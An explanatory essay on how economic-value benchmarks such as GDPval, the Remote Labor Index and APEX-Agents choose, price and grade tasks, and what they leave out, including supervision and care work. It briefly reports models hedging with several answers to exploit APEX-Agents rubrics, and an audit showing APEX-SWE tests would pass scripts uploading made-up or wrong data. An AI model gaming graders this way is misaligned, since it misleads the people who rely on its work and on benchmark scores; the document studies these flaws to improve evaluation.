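# What economic-value benchmarks leave out, including the work of overseeing AI

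## How economic-value benchmarks choose, price and grade work

An economic-value benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that people do for pay, and compares the results with a professional's work or with a standard written by a professional. Until 2025, developers mostly tested their models on exam questions, mathematics and programming problems, which are easy to mark but unlike the work in most jobs. Three broader tests appeared between September 2025 and January 2026: GDPval, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; and APEX-Agents, from Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. Scores on all three have risen quickly since, and people now cite them in arguments about jobs, about how close AI has come to human ability and about how dangerous it is.

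The claims such a number can support in those arguments depend on choices the makers made before any AI system started work. They had to decide which jobs to sample, which parts of each job to turn into test items, how to value each item, and who would judge the results. Each step excluded some work, mostly for practical reasons that the makers state openly. Work that does not end in a file was especially likely to be excluded, and this includes much of the work of supervising AI systems.

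### Occupations, tasks and deliverables

The vocabulary comes from labor statistics. An occupation is a kind of job, such as accountant or registered nurse, and a task is something people in that occupation regularly do. The standard American catalogue of both is O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, it lists task statements and survey ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. It also groups tasks under broader "work activities" that many occupations share. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O*NET, and the 29 benchmarks in Mercor's index touch 924 of those tasks.

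O*NET describes each task in a line of text. For penetration testers, who attack a company's computers at its own request, one of these lines is "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." Nobody can grade a line like this, so a benchmark maker has to turn it into a specific job with a written request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, which is the file or document the worker hands in. The benchmark then uses the deliverable to represent the task, and a handful of tasks to represent the occupation.

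GDPval prices a task by multiplying the hours a professional would need by the median hourly wage in the occupation, so a five-hour job at a median wage of $40 is priced at $200. The Remote Labor Index uses the fee that a freelancer charged. Both methods record what someone's time cost, and neither is meant to measure how much the client gained or how much a mistake would have cost.

### GDPval

GDPval is named after gross domestic product, the total value of what a country produces. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional and technical services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, so private detectives are listed under retail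 trade. Within each sector, they then chose the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages, meaning the number of workers times their average pay. A large occupation with modest pay can therefore rank above a small one with high pay, and the list includes order clerks and rental clerks as well as lawyers and financial managers. It has 44 occupations (retail has only four), whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

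For the digital test, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every O*NET task of an occupation as digital or not. They scored each task by averaging its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, each scaled to its maximum. An occupation's digital share is the sum of its digital tasks' scores divided by the sum of all its tasks' scores, and the cutoff is 60%. If an occupation had three tasks with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and GPT-4o labeled the first and third as digital, its share would be 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%, and the whole occupation would pass.

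Registered nurses qualified, which may seem surprising for such hands-on work. The way OpenAI describes the test probably explains why. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the model separates "knowledge work" from physical work and manual labor, and the 60% threshold applies to tasks that involve neither. Talking with a patient's family or settling a dispute between colleagues is not manual labor, so on that description it could count toward the threshold. But communication between people is outside the benchmark's scope, so in principle an occupation can qualify partly because of work that the benchmark does not test.

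According to a revised version of the paper *GDPVAL*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, the data budget was also too small to cover every industry, or every occupation within an industry, so the team began with the largest and plans to add more.

OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, and vetted them with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The professionals wrote requests based on work they had done, supplied a deliverable for each, and matched the requests to O*NET tasks. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. AI models also screened the submissions and flagged any that were not primarily computer work, looked too simple, or had no files attached. This screening was advisory, but it favored work that begins and ends as files. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per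 occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

The headline figure for task length is seven hours of expert time, but in the summary statistics for the full set, the mean is 8.6 hours and the median is four. Prices are also skewed, with a mean of $391, a median of $148 and a maximum of $32,029. Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what their contributors would charge, because they chose unusually experienced people.

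Grading is slow and expensive. For the 220 public tasks, professionals from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and a set of unlabeled deliverables, some from AI models and one from the human expert, and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders looked at each attempt. Their rankings produce the win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which graders judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The researchers acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who looked at the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time, so small differences between scores partly reflect the graders' taste.

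Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out manual and physical work, as well as tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people struggle to put in writing), personally identifiable information, proprietary software, or communication between individuals. The model also receives the full context in one prompt and answers once, with no chance to ask a question or revise after feedback. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a lawyer who might need to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right way to help.

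These limits of scope are declared, so it would be unfair to call them mistakes, but they are large. The 44 occupations include social workers, nurses, several kinds of manager and five kinds of first-line supervisor (of police, production workers, office staff, retail sales workers and non-retail sales workers). Much of a supervisor's day consists of the communication that the benchmark excludes, which leaves only the paperwork of supervision to be tested.

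The researchers tested one of the limits by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did worse on the shortened versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is some evidence that the detailed prompts make the models look more capable than they are. However, graders rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear as they would expect in real life. These findings can both be true, because a professional who sits down to write a report has often already worked out what it should contain.

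### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished jobs from freelancers. According to Scale AI, they chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable, so a benchmark maker has little to invent. They considered O*NET but used the job categories of Upwork, a large freelance platform, instead. They found that O*NET's activities, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions", are too generic to show which kinds of remote work a test covers, and that its occupations describe the continuing duties of long-term employees.

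Hired freelancers sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. After cleaning and filtering, 240 projects remained. They came from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and were mostly video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio and architecture. One project required five short product animations of a pair of earbuds, and another required furniture layouts and bathroom designs based on a scanned floor plan. Projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Where no client had paid for the work, the professional who did it estimated a fair price.

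A dollar of work on this index represents more human time than a dollar on GDPval. GDPval's averages imply roughly $45 an hour, while the Remote Labor Index totals a little over $140,000 for more than 6,000 hours, or about $23 an hour. The gap reflects GDPval's use of American wages and the Remote Labor Index's use of freelance rates. A higher-priced project is not necessarily harder for an AI. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly with the time a human needed.

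Mazeika and colleagues' list of exclusions is longer than GDPval's. They ruled out physical labor, open-ended roles, anything that needs a team or a conversation with the client, work on a client's live systems, and work whose quality can only be judged later, such as improving a website's search ranking. They excluded all coaching, recruiting, project management, customer service and quality-assurance testing, and most legal work because of personal data. They also dropped anything that a grader could not open in a web-based viewer, which removed desktop and mobile app development. They write that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

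One exclusion, by contrast, makes the test harder for AI. The researchers left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. This is a sensible way to leave room for measuring improvement, but it means that the score is not the share of freelance work that AI can do, as some early readers assumed. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks," but the figure described 240 projects that left out some of the easiest work for AI.

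Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, knowing which is which, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable passes. An evaluation took 11 minutes on average, compared with more than an hour for GDPval. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but nearly every AI deliverable at the time was a plain failure, which made agreement easy. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, some drawings looked like a child's, and some files would not open. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

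### APEX-Agents

The third benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), most closely resembles office work. It draws its tasks from three well-paid occupations: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one of them playing the client, and produced emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and slide decks. The researchers built 33 such "worlds," with an average of 166 files in each, and wrote 480 tasks set in them. For each task, an AI agent has to find what it needs among mostly irrelevant files.

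The tasks are shorter than in the other two benchmarks. The people who wrote them estimated that they take 1.8 hours on average, and professionals who attempted a sample of 96 from scratch took less time than estimated. In 422 of the 480 tasks the deliverable is a message, sometimes a single number, and the other 58 call for a new or edited file. Professionals wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of four criteria that are either true or false of the output, and an AI model checks them. The main score, Pass@1, is the chance that an agent meets every criterion on a single attempt. The AI judge agreed with human labels 98.5% of the time, which is plausible for criteria this concrete. The judge sees the agent's output and a log of the files it changed, but not the steps it took.

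Before building their benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. "Core activities" took up 47% of it, and the rest went to meetings, communications, administration, learning and unproductive time. The researchers drew on the breakdown of core activities to design the tasks, so even for these three occupations, the design started from slightly less than half of the working week. The agent can search the mailbox, but it works from one prompt and has nobody to answer its questions.

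The tasks are also deliberately difficult. While writing them, contributors could test them on leading models and adjust them in response. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) find it unclear how much this made the tasks less representative of ordinary work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
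| Makers | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Mercor |
| Work sampled | 44 occupations in nine sectors | 23 categories of freelance work | Banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 (240 in version 1.1) |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours | About 2 hours |
| How makers size the work | Hours × median wage | Freelancer's fee | Estimated hours |
| Who grades | Experts, blind | Three evaluators in the role of client | AI judge with a rubric |
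| Best score at launch | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) |
| Latest best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 82.4% (version 1.1) |

### Where the scores stand

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Arora (2025) reported in *GDPVAL* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by mid-December. Brand and Burnham put the top score in February 2026 at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%.

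A model that equals the experts would score above 50% on this scale, because a tie counts in the AI's favor. If two equally skilled professionals tied 20% of the time, each would win 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. With ties at 14%, the break-even point is 57%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, at 74%. On these tasks, these graders rated the model's deliverables better than the experts' more often than they rated them worse.

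More recent GDPval figures come from a variant that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on OpenAI's tasks. The variant rates models against each other on an Elo scale, as in chess. In the form that Brand and Burnham describe, it uses an AI judge and includes no human work, so it cannot produce a win-or-tie rate against human work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the variant's second version. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would lose about 56% of head-to-head comparisons with Sol. This is a modest step back, and Astra did better on several of the firm's other tests.

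On the Remote Labor Index, the best system at launch, an agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of projects, or about six. These were cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or just over 1%. The Center for AI Safety published new results in early July 2026 (date from the newsletter Import AI, 2026), with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

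Part of that rise comes from better tools and more time. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. These changes don't explain the whole rise, because an intermediate round with longer time limits and more software still produced only about 4%. The three models in the July round also scored very differently under much the same conditions, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, because its tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety kept human judges because an automated judge overrated the newest models by more than a factor of two. The Center also showed three of Fable 5's deliverables (a ring design, an advertisement,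 and a floor plan with renderings) and judged that a client would have rejected all three.

Scores on APEX-Agents have risen the most, but they are the hardest to interpret because the benchmark changed along the way. The best score was 24.0% in January 2026 and 30% in February. Later in the year, Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported 49.6%. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, explain that in early July they found models giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. Models could hedge without losing points because the rubric checked only whether the right answer was present. The new version, from September, has 80 tasks per occupation, a judge that gives hedged answers zero, and extra information in the files so that each question has a single findable answer. The clearer tasks raised scores overall.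 Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score at the changeover, 68.6%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%.

The rise from 24% to 82% should not be read as one continuous trend, because the benchmark changed partway through. Models did improve before the change, reaching 49.6% on the original version, and they improved after it, but nobody knows how much of the jump in between came from the models. The original setup may also have held models back. Brand and Burnham suspected this in February, because it made agents use dozens of special-purpose tools when a plain command line would have been enough. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) later tested this on all 480 original tasks and found that agents with a command line did better than agents without one. Scores from a single attempt also overstate how reliable even the best systems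 are. GPT-6 Astra, which Bennett and colleagues found the most consistent, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

### What the scores are for

Benchmark makers argue that testing what models can do directly can indicate their economic relevance before the statistics do. Economists can measure AI's effect through adoption rates, usage data or GDP growth, but all of these arrive late. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. The argument is a good one, since anyone who had waited for productivity figures would have learned very little about AI from the past two years.

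In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, written for Mercor in October, Barton (2026) observes that AI seems to be adding only slightly, if at all, to US productivity growth while benchmark scores rise sharply. Barton had 12 junior accountants attempt simplified versions of Mercor's accounting tasks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. The mismatch between scores and productivity therefore remains when AI is compared with real workers. The lag that Patwardhan and colleagues describe may fully explain it, in which case the gains will follow once firms reorganize. Or the parts of a job that the benchmarks leave out may now be limiting productivity, in which case higher scores on the same kind of task will add less and less. The benchmarks cannot show which explanation is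 right, because both predict the same scores.

The boundary of "economically valuable work" also matters because OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." What counts as AGI therefore depends on what counts as economically valuable work. GDPval's win-or-tie rate does not measure how close AGI is by this definition, though a reader could easily think it does because the benchmark's full title uses nearly the same words. GDPval covers work delivered as self-contained files in 44 occupations, which is well short of "most" work, and answering one fully specified prompt is a weak test of autonomy. In its announcement, OpenAI does not claim that GDPval measures progress toward AGI, and it cautions that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that could be written down.

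Brand and Burnham reviewed all three benchmarks and asked what a high score would imply. They expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. AI systems with near-perfect scores would change daily work in these professions much as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing fewer tasks themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking the AI's output. High scores would not imply the automation of whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and too cut off from the policies, history and unfinished work of a real workplace. They add that the Remote Labor Index leaves out most remote labor and that GDPval leaves out many sources of GDP.

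That verdict dates from February 2026, when the best models were much weaker than they are now, so it may be out of date. In a small test since then, Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That includes the two that lead its index of general AI capability. The test covered only one employer and one kind of research.

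## What counts as an omission, and how large the omissions are

Epoch AI's staff know what their own work involves, so they could judge that none of the six models met Epoch's standard. Someone who has only a benchmark score must first work out which parts of a job the score covers. A benchmark omits any part of the job that a worker could do badly or skip without lowering the score.

What counts as an omission depends on what a reader takes the score to describe. Order clerks answer the telephone as well as fill in forms, and OpenAI states that GDPval leaves out communication between people. Even with that disclosure, the calls are an omission if a reader treats the score as evidence about order clerks' work as a whole, but not if the reader treats it as evidence only about their documents.

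### Five filters

A benchmark can leave out work because it has no price, is not digital, cannot be specified in one prompt, leaves no file to grade, or does not yet appear in any list of occupations. These reasons overlap, but each can exclude work that the others would not.

GDPval ranks occupations by total wages, which does not count unpaid work. The treasurer of a tenants' association may keep the books as carefully as a professional but earns nothing, and so adds nothing to that total. This omission is small because paid bookkeepers do much the same work, so a test of their work is also evidence about the treasurer's. The omission is larger when unpaid work has no close paid counterpart.

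The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) excludes local photography as physical labor because the photographer has to be on site, even if the client receives only digital files. GDPval applies its digital-work filter to whole occupations, so an occupation that falls just short of the cutoff loses all of its tasks, including the digital ones.

The request "make this game more fun" illustrates the third filter. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write test tasks, lists it as a task to reject because the grading would be subjective. The guide also requires a description complete enough that two experts could use it to write separate checking programs that accept the same answers. Game designers are paid to make games more fun, and they hand over a file at the end, but they learn what the request means by watching people play. GDPval allows more subjectivity because its human graders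 can weigh style and relevance, but its prompts still have to contain the full context.

A supervisor who settles a quarrel between two clerks gets them working together the following week but produces no file to grade. A benchmark could include a task to write a plan for the conversation, but grading the plan would not measure whether the clerks worked together afterward.

The last filter removes work that is too new for the lists. Directing a group of AI agents and reviewing what they did was hardly anyone's job in 2021, and *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) warns that some tasks may have emerged since O*NET described the occupations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses the November 2021 and May 2026 versions of O*NET to measure how much of each occupation consists of carrying out work rather than evaluating it. Across occupations, the two sets of figures have a correlation of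 0.996. Generative AI spread through offices between those dates, so either the balance between execution and evaluation hardly changed in any occupation or the descriptions have not caught up, and the correlation alone cannot show which. Mazeika and colleagues tried to include newer work by hiring freelancers to supply kinds of projects missing from Upwork's categories, and obtained seven.

Their collection also shows that declared exclusion rules account for only about half of the missing categories. The rules removed 21 of Upwork's 64 categories and left 43, but the finished index covers only 23. The other 20 were eligible but had no project left after the team cut about 550 submissions to 240.

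### Scope boundaries and evaluation gaps

Benchmark makers leave some things out on purpose, while other omissions are faults in the test. To tell them apart, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record with four fields. The represented activity is the kind of work a task stands for. The tested setting is the materials, tools and role the AI is given, and the point in the workflow where it starts. The required work product is whatever the work must leave for the next person or system, including any traces they need, such as the source of a figure. The evaluated result is the part of that product the grading checks.

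The first three fields come from research on how professions divide up problems, how people rely on the materials at hand, and how work passes from one group to another. The fourth comes from validity theory, the study of which conclusions a test score can support.

For the first field, Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 work activities: analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, procedure execution, representation (speaking for a client or organization), coordination, creative production, fabrication, appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement. Analysis has the most statements (1,732) and rule enforcement the fewest (30), but these counts don't measure how many people do the work or how long they spend on it. The list also leaves out occupations that need less than a medium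 amount of preparation and, among the remaining occupations, direct physical labor and routine clerical work.

Activity labels are deliberately coarse. Two analysis tasks can share a label even if one requires a number and the other a memo that a colleague can check. The third field records this difference, and comparing it with the fourth shows which requirements the grading doesn't check. Hua and colleagues classify each omission by where the unchecked requirement comes from. If the requirement is in the task materials or follows directly from the benchmark's own claim, the omission is an evaluation gap. If it comes only from knowing how such work normally proceeds, the omission is a scope boundary, and the score remains valid for what the makers claimed.

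One of GDPval's public tasks contains both kinds of omission. In the prompt, the AI is a federal grant manager who must build a tool to assess the risk of funding an applicant. The prompt names the federal rules that apply but includes no reference files. In a real agency, someone would have to sign off on the tool and take responsibility for it, and the agency would have to archive it. The prompt mentions neither step and OpenAI never claimed to test them, so these two omissions are scope boundaries.

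The evaluation gaps are in the task's public 54-point rubric, which covers criteria including formatting, length, topics and citations. The prompt requires the tool to work for all types of applicant, but the rubric doesn't check this. The prompt also makes an exception for conflicts of interest, but the rubric requires a yes/no question on every topic, so a tool that correctly followed the prompt could lose points. GDPval's headline scores are less vulnerable to this problem, because they come from experts who compare whole deliverables and may notice what the rubric misses. Hua and colleagues examined only this one GDPval task in detail, so their work doesn't show how common such gaps are among the 220 tasks.

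A benchmark can also omit something it claims to measure. OfficeQA Pro, a test built on old US Treasury bulletins, claims to measure reasoning grounded in documents. One task is to compare defense spending in 1940 and 1953, adjusted for inflation. The grading checks only the final number, so a model that remembered or guessed the answer would score the same as one that found the right tables.

The rule depends heavily on how makers word their claims. Mazeika and colleagues introduce the Remote Labor Index as a measure of AI's ability to automate remote work, which plainly includes talking to clients, but they also list such conversations among their exclusions. Whether the missing conversations are a gap or a boundary depends on which statement counts as the claim. Makers can also turn gaps into boundaries by claiming less. The narrower claim is more honest, but readers learn nothing new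 about the rest of the job.

### Passing with the wrong data

The clearest evaluation gaps in the study are in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor, which also makes APEX-Agents. In one task, an agent has to write a script that uploads a file of users to a simulated cloud service. Six automated tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with those in the original file.

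Hua and colleagues deliberately wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When the researchers added one check that compared the rows, the three bad scripts failed and the official solution still passed.

| Field | Grant tool (GDPval) | File upload (APEX-SWE) |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Design | Procedure execution, record-keeping |
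| Tested setting | Role of grant manager, no reference files, rules named in the prompt | User file, credentials, simulated cloud service |
| Required work product | A risk-assessment tool that meets the request | A working script and an upload that matches the user file |
| Evaluated result | Experts' overall comparison; rubric for format, topics and citations | Script runs; file has the right place and format and is not empty |
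| Scope boundary | Sign-off and archiving | Putting the script into regular use |
| Evaluation gap | Conflict-of-interest exception and all applicant types (rubric only) | Whether the rows match |

In October 2026 the team audited all 25 public tasks of this type, in which an agent connects business and cloud services. In 12 tasks, the tests check everything that should come from the source data against that data; in ten they check some of it, and in three they check none. An agent could therefore alter source data in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass. The researchers concluded this from the test code and confirmed it in two tasks by running altered scripts. In one of those tasks, the agent is supposed to archive help desk tickets. A script passes all 14 tests even though it never contacts the help desk, uploads a table with headings and no rows, and reports zero tickets.

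Of the 13 tasks with weak tests, 11 produce many records or values, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce only one. This is consistent with test writers checking whatever is easiest, since a single value takes one comparison and a table takes one for every cell.

Two researchers coded the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of 25. A third later agreed on all 25, but only after the team had refined its definitions on those same tasks, so the perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The larger limitation is that the audit shows what the tests would accept, not what AI agents submitted, so it gives no estimate of how many passing solutions contained wrong data. The problem extends beyond Mercor. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found flawed checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks.

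### How much of the labor market the benchmarks reach

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure omissions across many benchmarks. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, in which an AI agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resemble work. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O*NET's job families and work activities, then compared the results with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations. They also had a Claude model label the O*NET tasks as digital or physical to calculate each field's digital share.

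Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US jobs. Management is 88% digital by the study's count but gets 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%, and architecture and engineering are 71% digital and get 0.7%. Among work activities, much of the benchmarking effort goes to "getting information" and "working with computers", and very little goes to interaction with other people, which nearly every job involves.

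Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favor fields where they can easily write instructions and verify results. They inferred this from the pattern and did not ask benchmark makers for their reasons, but other work shows convenience limiting what gets included. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) aimed to choose software by its share of GDP. From about 16,600 applications, it kept the 3,400 or so that could run for free in an isolated environment, without an online account or special hardware. It tried to replace the other four-fifths with similar programs. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds that the tasks in such environments are limited by what a computer can verify.

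Convenience probably explains only part of the focus on programming. Wang and colleagues point out that better programming can speed up work in many other fields, which is a good reason to test it heavily. People who build AI benchmarks also tend to be programmers and know what good code looks like.

GPT-5 did the matching, and human checkers agreed with it about 90% of the time in one account of the validation and slightly more in another. An error rate near 10% is too small to account for the dominance of computing, but it could easily distort a share as small as 0.3%. The digital labels have a different weakness, because the prompt allowed only "digital" or "physical" as answers, and a manager's meeting or negotiation is not clearly either. If the model labeled most conversations "digital," the 88% for management includes a good deal of work that no file-based test could capture.

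Another recent study shows how much such labels can depend on their design. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used much the same instrument as Wang and colleagues for a different question. They had seven AI models judge which O*NET tasks AI could speed up substantially. Whether they counted more or fewer exposed workers than an influential 2023 study depended on how much credit they gave to tasks that would need software nobody has built yet. They found that no data could settle how much credit to give.

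Benchmarks with more tasks also have more influence on the counts. Wang and colleagues limited this by taking no more than 300 tasks from most of them, but one programming-heavy benchmark still contributed 860, compared with 220 for GDPval and nine for the Remote Labor Index. The method gives no extra weight to the most cited benchmarks. The percentages are based on 19,179 examples, which matches neither the sample nor the full total. That figure may count a task once for every field it was matched to.

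The study includes only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index because the index's makers keep 230 of its 240 tasks private. Including the rest would have enlarged the study's sample by about 2%, so the overall results would hardly change. However, we can learn almost nothing from nine tasks about the coverage of the index itself.

The legal figure depends most on which benchmarks are included. At 0.3% of 19,179, it represents fewer than 60 examples. The 43 benchmarks don't include APEX-Agents, which covers corporate law. If a third of its 480 tasks are legal, adding it would raise the legal share to about 1.1%. The study also excludes older question-and-answer tests such as LegalBench, because it covers only agents. The management figure is less sensitive to such choices because it rests on more examples and management is a far larger field.

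A second count, using a different method, also found little testing of work with people. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks to O*NET's 41 general work activities and found that they covered only 24. The other 17 are physical and managerial, and include staffing, coaching, and resolving conflicts. More than 300 of the benchmarks involve "processing information." Hudson took the benchmarks from a website that collects published scores, so the count of zero for resolving conflicts may be too low. Wang and colleagues' collection, for example, includes Sotopia, in which AI models act out thousands of social situations.

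Coverage figures like these also depend on how finely one divides the work. Patwardhan and colleagues find 26 of the 41 activities in GDPval's 220 public tasks alone, two more than Hudson found in 452 benchmarks, presumably because they let a single task count toward several activities. Wang and colleagues, who do the same, find about 35 of the 41 across their collection. At the level of individual O*NET tasks, GDPval's public set covers 208 of 1,470, or 14%, and Mercor's count for its 29 benchmarks is 5%. The lower figures are more informative about whole jobs, because one spreadsheet exercise counts as covering "analyzing data" but leaves out most of an analyst's tasks.

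### Every test is a sample

One could object that such omissions are normal. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks has to leave out nearly everything, so a list of missing work may show only that the benchmark is finite. People trust driving tests even though they don't include every road.

The objection holds for random omissions. If the makers drew tasks at random from all the work in question, the missing tasks would resemble the included ones, and leaving them out would only add noise. The latest pass rate on the Remote Labor Index is roughly 16%. With 240 tasks, that gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which four times as many tasks would halve.

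The five filters remove work based on its characteristics, not at random, so adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't correct the omission. Suppose a fraction p of a job is the kind of work a benchmark tests, and an AI succeeds at a share a of that work and a share b of the rest. Its true success rate on the whole job is pa + (1 − p)b. The benchmark score is a, so it is off by (1 − p)(a − b).

Suppose only half of a job is testable, and an AI succeeds at 80% of that half and 30% of the other. The benchmark shows 80%, but the success rate on the whole job is 55%. If the next model reaches 95% on the testable half and makes no progress on the rest, the score rises by 15 points while the success rate on the whole job rises by 7.5, so the benchmark overstates the rate of progress as well as the level.

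Omissions can also make AI look worse than it is, as with the easy writing projects missing from the Remote Labor Index. Most of the other exclusions probably make AI look better than it is. Developers train AI agents on tasks whose results a program can check, and benchmark makers prefer those tasks for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also examined records of agents at work and found that they did best on self-contained work and struggled to coordinate with others or find information. Those agents are now at least nine months old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

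A narrow test can still be useful if its scores predict performance on the work it leaves out. Hua and colleagues accept using simple tests to rank models or forecast their performance when someone has demonstrated that link. If AI abilities rise together, GDPval could be a good guide to work very different from its tasks, but checking this requires measuring AI performance on the omitted work at least once.

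## Care: work whose value is not in a deliverable

Care is a hard test of whether scores on written work predict performance on the work that benchmarks leave out. Families do much of it without pay, carers do most of it in person, and a nurse who helps an old man eat his lunch produces no file to submit.

### What counts as care

*Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), an extract from a 1993 book of political theory, presents a broad definition of care by Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher. They define care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world, including their bodies, themselves and their surroundings, "so that we can live in it as well as possible." By this definition, mending a broken object is care, but playing, making art and marketing a new product generally are not, because they have other aims.

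This definition is so wide that it is little help in finding what benchmarks omit. It counts fixing a software bug as care, because that keeps part of the world in repair, and benchmarks already include many bugs to fix. Care in the narrower sense is work that meets the needs of a particular dependent person, where the relationship is part of what the carer provides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* likewise ties care to relationships and to people who are dependent and vulnerable. The economist Nancy Folbre, in *What Care Produces*, distinguishes care by its result. It produces, develops and maintains human capabilities, such as health, education and the freedom to live as one wants. On her account, the product of care is a change in a person, which a grader can't inspect as they would a file.

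Care overlaps with service work, but a carer starts from what someone needs, which may not be what they ask for, and often has to know the person to tell the difference. A hotel receptionist, by contrast, deals with what guests ask for, and guests lose little if a colleague takes over the desk.

A kind manner in conversation isn't care either, because a chatbot can express sympathy without anyone taking responsibility for what happens next. Tronto objects to treating care purely as a feeling or an attitude, and remarks that people who say they care about world hunger but do nothing about it don't know what the word means. But for Tronto, care in the full sense requires both the activity and the disposition. A nursing home worker who checks vital signs and thinks of it only as a job does caring work without caring in that full sense.

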